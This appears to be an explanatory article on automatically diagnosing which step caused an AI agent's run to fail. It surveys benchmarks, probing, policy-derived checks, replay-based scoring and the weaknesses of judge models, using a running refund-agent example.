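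Zhang and colleagues published their 184 labelled runs in 2025 as a test set called Who&When. It has 126 short runs, which average nine steps, and 58 long runs, which average 29. In their tests, step accuracy reached 25.5% on the short runs and 8.8% on the long ones.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models:

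| Judge | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

Judges have improved a lot since 2025, but the table covers too few runs to rank them. The percentages correspond to 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long runs is a single run. Opus 4.8 diagnosed 11 of the 28 long runs correctly, so its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%.

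Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible, because Ma and colleagues found that about half of the labels they re-examined were uncertain. The judges also did not have the inputs to each step.

### What small models know but don't state

Zheng and colleagues also tested seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate faulty steps from the rest using the model's internal representation of each step's last token. On new runs, the probe picked the step with the highest score as the faulty one.

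For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short runs and 28.6% of long ones. When the researchers prompted the same model to identify the step, the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3% and 7.1%. The model evidently held information about the faulty step that was missing from its answers. Part of the gap may also come from the probe's training on labelled runs, which could have taught it what annotators tend to mark, while the prompted model had no examples.

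The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer. That raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on short runs and 10.7% on long ones. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, and nobody has shown that the large commercial models have a similar gap.

### Turning specifications and policies into checks

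*AgentRx* gives the judge evidence to work from. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes the procedure:

1. The software converts the log into a standard format.
2. It writes checks from the tools' specifications and the company's policies. Each check has a condition that determines when it applies.
3. It runs the checks on every step and records each violation with the evidence for it.
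4. A judge reads this record and names the first error from which the run couldn't recover, along with its category.

For the refund agent, one check might apply only when it calls the payment tool and require staff approval for any amount above €40. If the agent paid €48 without approval, the record would show the step, the rule and the missing approval.

On 115 labelled failures, *AgentRx* was more accurate than plain prompting by 23.6 percentage points at locating the faulty step and by 22.9 points at naming the failure category. A newer version of *AgentRx*, with 170 runs, reports an average relative improvement of 75% over earlier work in locating the step.

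These checks can find only violations that are visible in the run. If the carrier's feed gives 11 June instead of 16 June, the date still has the right format and the agent still follows the policy, so every check passes. To catch the error, the shop would have to add a check that compares the feed with the proof of delivery.

### Searching very long logs

A judge that reads a long log tends to settle on the first plausible explanation. Raj and colleagues therefore treat diagnosis as a search, asking the judge three more times after its first answer to challenge that answer and look for evidence it hasn't examined. They tested this on 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens, more than 100 times the median for the short Who&When runs.

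When the researchers asked Opus 4.8 to search for new evidence, its F1 score rose from 0.471 to 0.608. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly named causes. When they only asked it to reconsider, it reached 0.479. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either request.

On short runs, where the judge had already read nearly everything, the extra questions often pressured it into replacing right answers with wrong ones. An investigator should therefore ask only once about a six-step refund, but further questions are more likely to help with a log hundreds of pages long.

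### Learning without labelled steps

Labeling the faulty step by hand in enough runs to train a judge is expensive. *AgenTracer* produces the labels automatically by replaying runs and planting faults. Its eight-billion-parameter judge outperformed much larger models of 2025 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains on 103 successful runs and looks for steps in failed runs that depart from them.

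Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use runs that they know failed, without knowing which step went wrong. An open model reads the runs, and software scores each step by how far the model's internal signals differ from the patterns that most steps share. The highest score often belongs to a step after the mistake. For example, a wrong tool argument can look ordinary, while the error messages and retries that follow look very unusual.

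To correct for this, the researchers pass some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they depend on:

new score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

- S(i) is the step's original score.
- B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much attention the model pays to step i when it reads each of them.
- γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the refund agent miscounts the weeks at step 4, multiplies at step 5 and makes a payment that the bank rejects at step 6. The original scores are 3, 2 and 4, so step 6 looks worst. If steps 5 and 6 draw equally on step 4, then B(4) is 3. With γ at 0.5, step 4 rises to 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. Step 5 rises to 2 + 2 = 4, and step 6 stays at 4 because nothing follows it, so the miscount now has the highest score.

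With a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, this method found the right step in 47.6% of short Who&When runs and 34.5% of long ones. The commercial models did about as well in the retest, although the two studies used different samples. The researchers still needed some labelled runs to choose the settings.

### Failures that researchers cause on purpose

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids disputes over human labels by causing each failure. Its software exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, makes the agent commit an error at a chosen step and lets it continue. According to *ReCast*, the dataset includes only runs in which the error turned success into failure. The dataset has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent systems and covers text, images and video.

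However, planting an error can leave traces in the wording. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step's reasoning without seeing any other step. It found the planted error in all 311 runs by an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another system. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read the whole run, found it in only 56% to 59% of the text-game runs. A high score on these runs therefore doesn't show that a judge can compare a step with what came before it. The errors may have been obvious from their wording, or planting them may have changed the wording, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

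The text-game runs contained an even simpler clue. The agent's steps after the planted error had no written reasoning, so the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. Small judge models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, these judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4.2 and 9.0 points. A judge with a near-perfect benchmark score could therefore be almost useless on a company's own logs.

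Which judge does better can also depend on whether the failures are planted or natural. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that read one step at a time each got 50.3% right overall on AFTraj, which contains both kinds. The classifier did better on planted failures (65.7% against 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones (54.5% against 20.0%). The natural failures also came from a different mix of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Results on natural failures are still the better guide for choosing a judge, because those are the failures a team has to investigate.

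### The last-step shortcut

A judge can sometimes score well without reading the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measured how often simple rules pick the labelled step. The paper's own datasets consist of failed runs by agents that handle airline or retail requests.

| Failed runs | Best simple rule | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
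| Retail, Llama 3.1 8B | Always name the last step | 96% |
| Airline, Llama 3.1 8B | Always name the last step | 88% |
| Airline, Llama 3.1 70B | Always name the last step | 67% |
| Airline, Qwen2.5 7B | Always name the last step | 15% |
| Who&When, short | Always name the first step | 16% |
| Who&When, long | Always name the last step | 12% |

The last-step rule works in the first three rows because those agents mostly failed by giving up. They took no harmful action to correct, so the labels mark the step where they stopped, usually the last one. Naagarajan and Streif also looked for an action after which the correct sequence of steps could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). On failures where such an action was confirmed, the last-step rule did little better than guessing.

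One recommended measure of a judge is its accuracy minus that of the best simple rule. GPT-5.6 Terra's 52.4% on short Who&When runs is about 36 points above that rule, and Opus 4.8's 39.3% on long runs is about 27 points above. These gains are approximate because the retest used only some of the runs, but they indicate that current judges do much more than guess from a step's position in the run. In 2025, judges reached 8.8% on long runs, which was below the last-step rule's accuracy.

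The judge's prompt also needs to define the decisive step the way the labels do. On the airline runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a Mistral judge named the labelled step 41% of the time. That rose to 85% after Naagarajan and Streif instructed it to treat the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step. An investigator who asks only "where did it go wrong?" may get a step that is reasonable under a different definition.

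### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

ReplayRCA, the test by Canale and Soulis, doesn't use labels. Its agents work in a simulated online shop, where they calculate compensation for late deliveries, process product recalls and record damaged stock. The 62 failures in the test come from small models that usually failed the same task again when they started over.

Each of 13 judges was given the whole run and told that it had failed, but not why. The judge then had to choose one step and a replacement action for it. The original agent continued from the replacement action five times. The judge's score was the agent's success rate in those five attempts minus the success rate of the placebo replays.

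The test shows that current models can often repair a failure with one action, but it doesn't rank them reliably. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points (plausible range 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of judges was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. In a separate trial at that setting, Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

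There were five failures that no judge repaired. Runs with many kinds of error were especially hard to repair, with an average gain of only 13.4 points across the 13 runs where the final check found three or more kinds. This is expected when a single correction leaves other faults in place.

Canale and Soulis also checked whether agreement with a label predicts a successful repair. The label for each run was the step that most of the other judges chose. The judges' rankings by agreement and by repair had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-6 Astra came first on agreement and eighth on repair. The last-step shortcut didn't work well either, as GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1 when it was forced to correct the last step.

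A model can also be better at explaining a failure afterwards than at preventing it live. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 on the finished runs but +30.6 when it had to intervene while they were in progress. Three other models showed no significant gap.

A repair can succeed without identifying the source of the fault. In the €24 refund case, a judge could replace the final payment with one of €48, and the run would succeed whether the fault lay in the carrier's feed, the reading of the policy, the count of weeks or a learned bias. Canale and Soulis accept this, because their test credits any correction that works. But the shop still wouldn't know what to fix before the next claim.

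### Judges disagree with one another

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested several judges on 47 failed runs and ten successful ones included as decoys. Three judges from different model families named exactly the same step in only three of the 57 runs. GPT-5.5 reported no mistake in 11 of the failed runs, and o3 reported none in 13. The GPT-6 judges reported a mistake in eight of the ten decoys, and a test containing only failed runs would make a judge with this tendency look better than it is.

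The study also continued runs from points before and after a labelled step to measure the agent's chance of success at each. The chance didn't drop at 9 of the 12 steps that a model had labelled, or at 5 of the 10 that a person had labelled. The samples are small, but the results are a reason to check human diagnoses by replay as well.

Agreement between judges is still somewhat useful. In ReplayRCA, diagnoses that named the step chosen by most of the other judges gained 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for diagnoses that named other steps. Easier failures may produce both more agreement and more repairs, so the difference doesn't prove that a majority vote improves a diagnosis.

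### Few tests ask for the source

Step and agent accuracy measure where a run went wrong. *AgentRx* also asks why, but its nine categories correspond only partly to the four sources:

| *AgentRx* category | Closest source |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted tool output | Reading of documents, or reasoning if the agent miscalculated |
| Invented information, departure from the plan, malformed tool call | Reasoning |
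| Misunderstood goal | Reasoning, or misreading of the request |
| System failure, missing information from the user | Upstream inputs |
| No suitable tool, blocked by a safeguard | None |

"System failure" covers lost connections and unavailable tools. The list has no obvious place for learned bias or for a wrong date that arrives without an error message.

*Who&When Pro* labels 18 types of error, grouped under perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. None of these groups covers learned bias. Most methods don't try to name the type of error. When *DeFA* (2026) compared methods on 300 *Who&When Pro* runs, only *DeFA* itself and three basic ways of prompting a judge did.

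Raj and colleagues come closer to asking for the source, because their judges assign the fault to the model, the harness, the environment or the program that grades the result. These categories can separate a bad input from a bad decision, but "the model" covers misreadings, reasoning errors and learned bias. *Verifying the Verifiers* similarly asks whether the agent failed a programming task or the task itself was defective. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.929), and the best judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges too often blamed the task for the agent's mistakes.

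Some tests exclude runs that failed because of upstream faults. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* started with 100 failed runs and discarded 12 in which the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A judge's score on the other 88 doesn't measure whether the judge would recognise an upstream fault, such as a false date from a carrier.

None of these tests measures whether a judge can detect learned bias, because they show the judge one run at a time, and planting an error at one step can't reproduce a difference between groups of cases. An investigator who suspects bias still needs the paired test, whatever a judge concludes from the log.

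### When to accept a model's diagnosis

A judge is most useful when it points to something the investigator can check quickly. If its diagnosis is that the feed and the proof of delivery give different dates, the investigator can open both records. Those records are then the evidence for the fault, and the judge has only saved reading time. The shop can also use unchecked diagnoses to decide which of hundreds of minor failures to examine first, since a mistake there does little harm.

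The shop should correct the suspected cause, not just the final payment, and replay the run before it rewrites the agent's instructions, replaces the model or asks the carrier for money. The shop also needs a replay when judges choose different steps, or when one judge changes its answer on a second attempt. GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time when Canale and Soulis asked it twice about the same runs.

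A person has to check any diagnosis that depends on facts outside the log, such as when the parcel arrived or which policy was in force. A person also has to check the diagnosis when it could lead to an accusation of discrimination or tampering, or when companies disagree about who should pay. The person should start from the original records, because an AI judge's explanation can make a wrong step look convincing.

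A team can find out how far to trust a particular AI judge by testing it on the team's own past runs. The test should include failures that occurred naturally and whose causes were confirmed by replay, along with successful runs to check how often the judge reports a fault where there is none. The judge should receive the full inputs, the correct result if known, and a definition of the step it has to find. If it does no better than always picking the last step, the team shouldn't use it to choose repairs.
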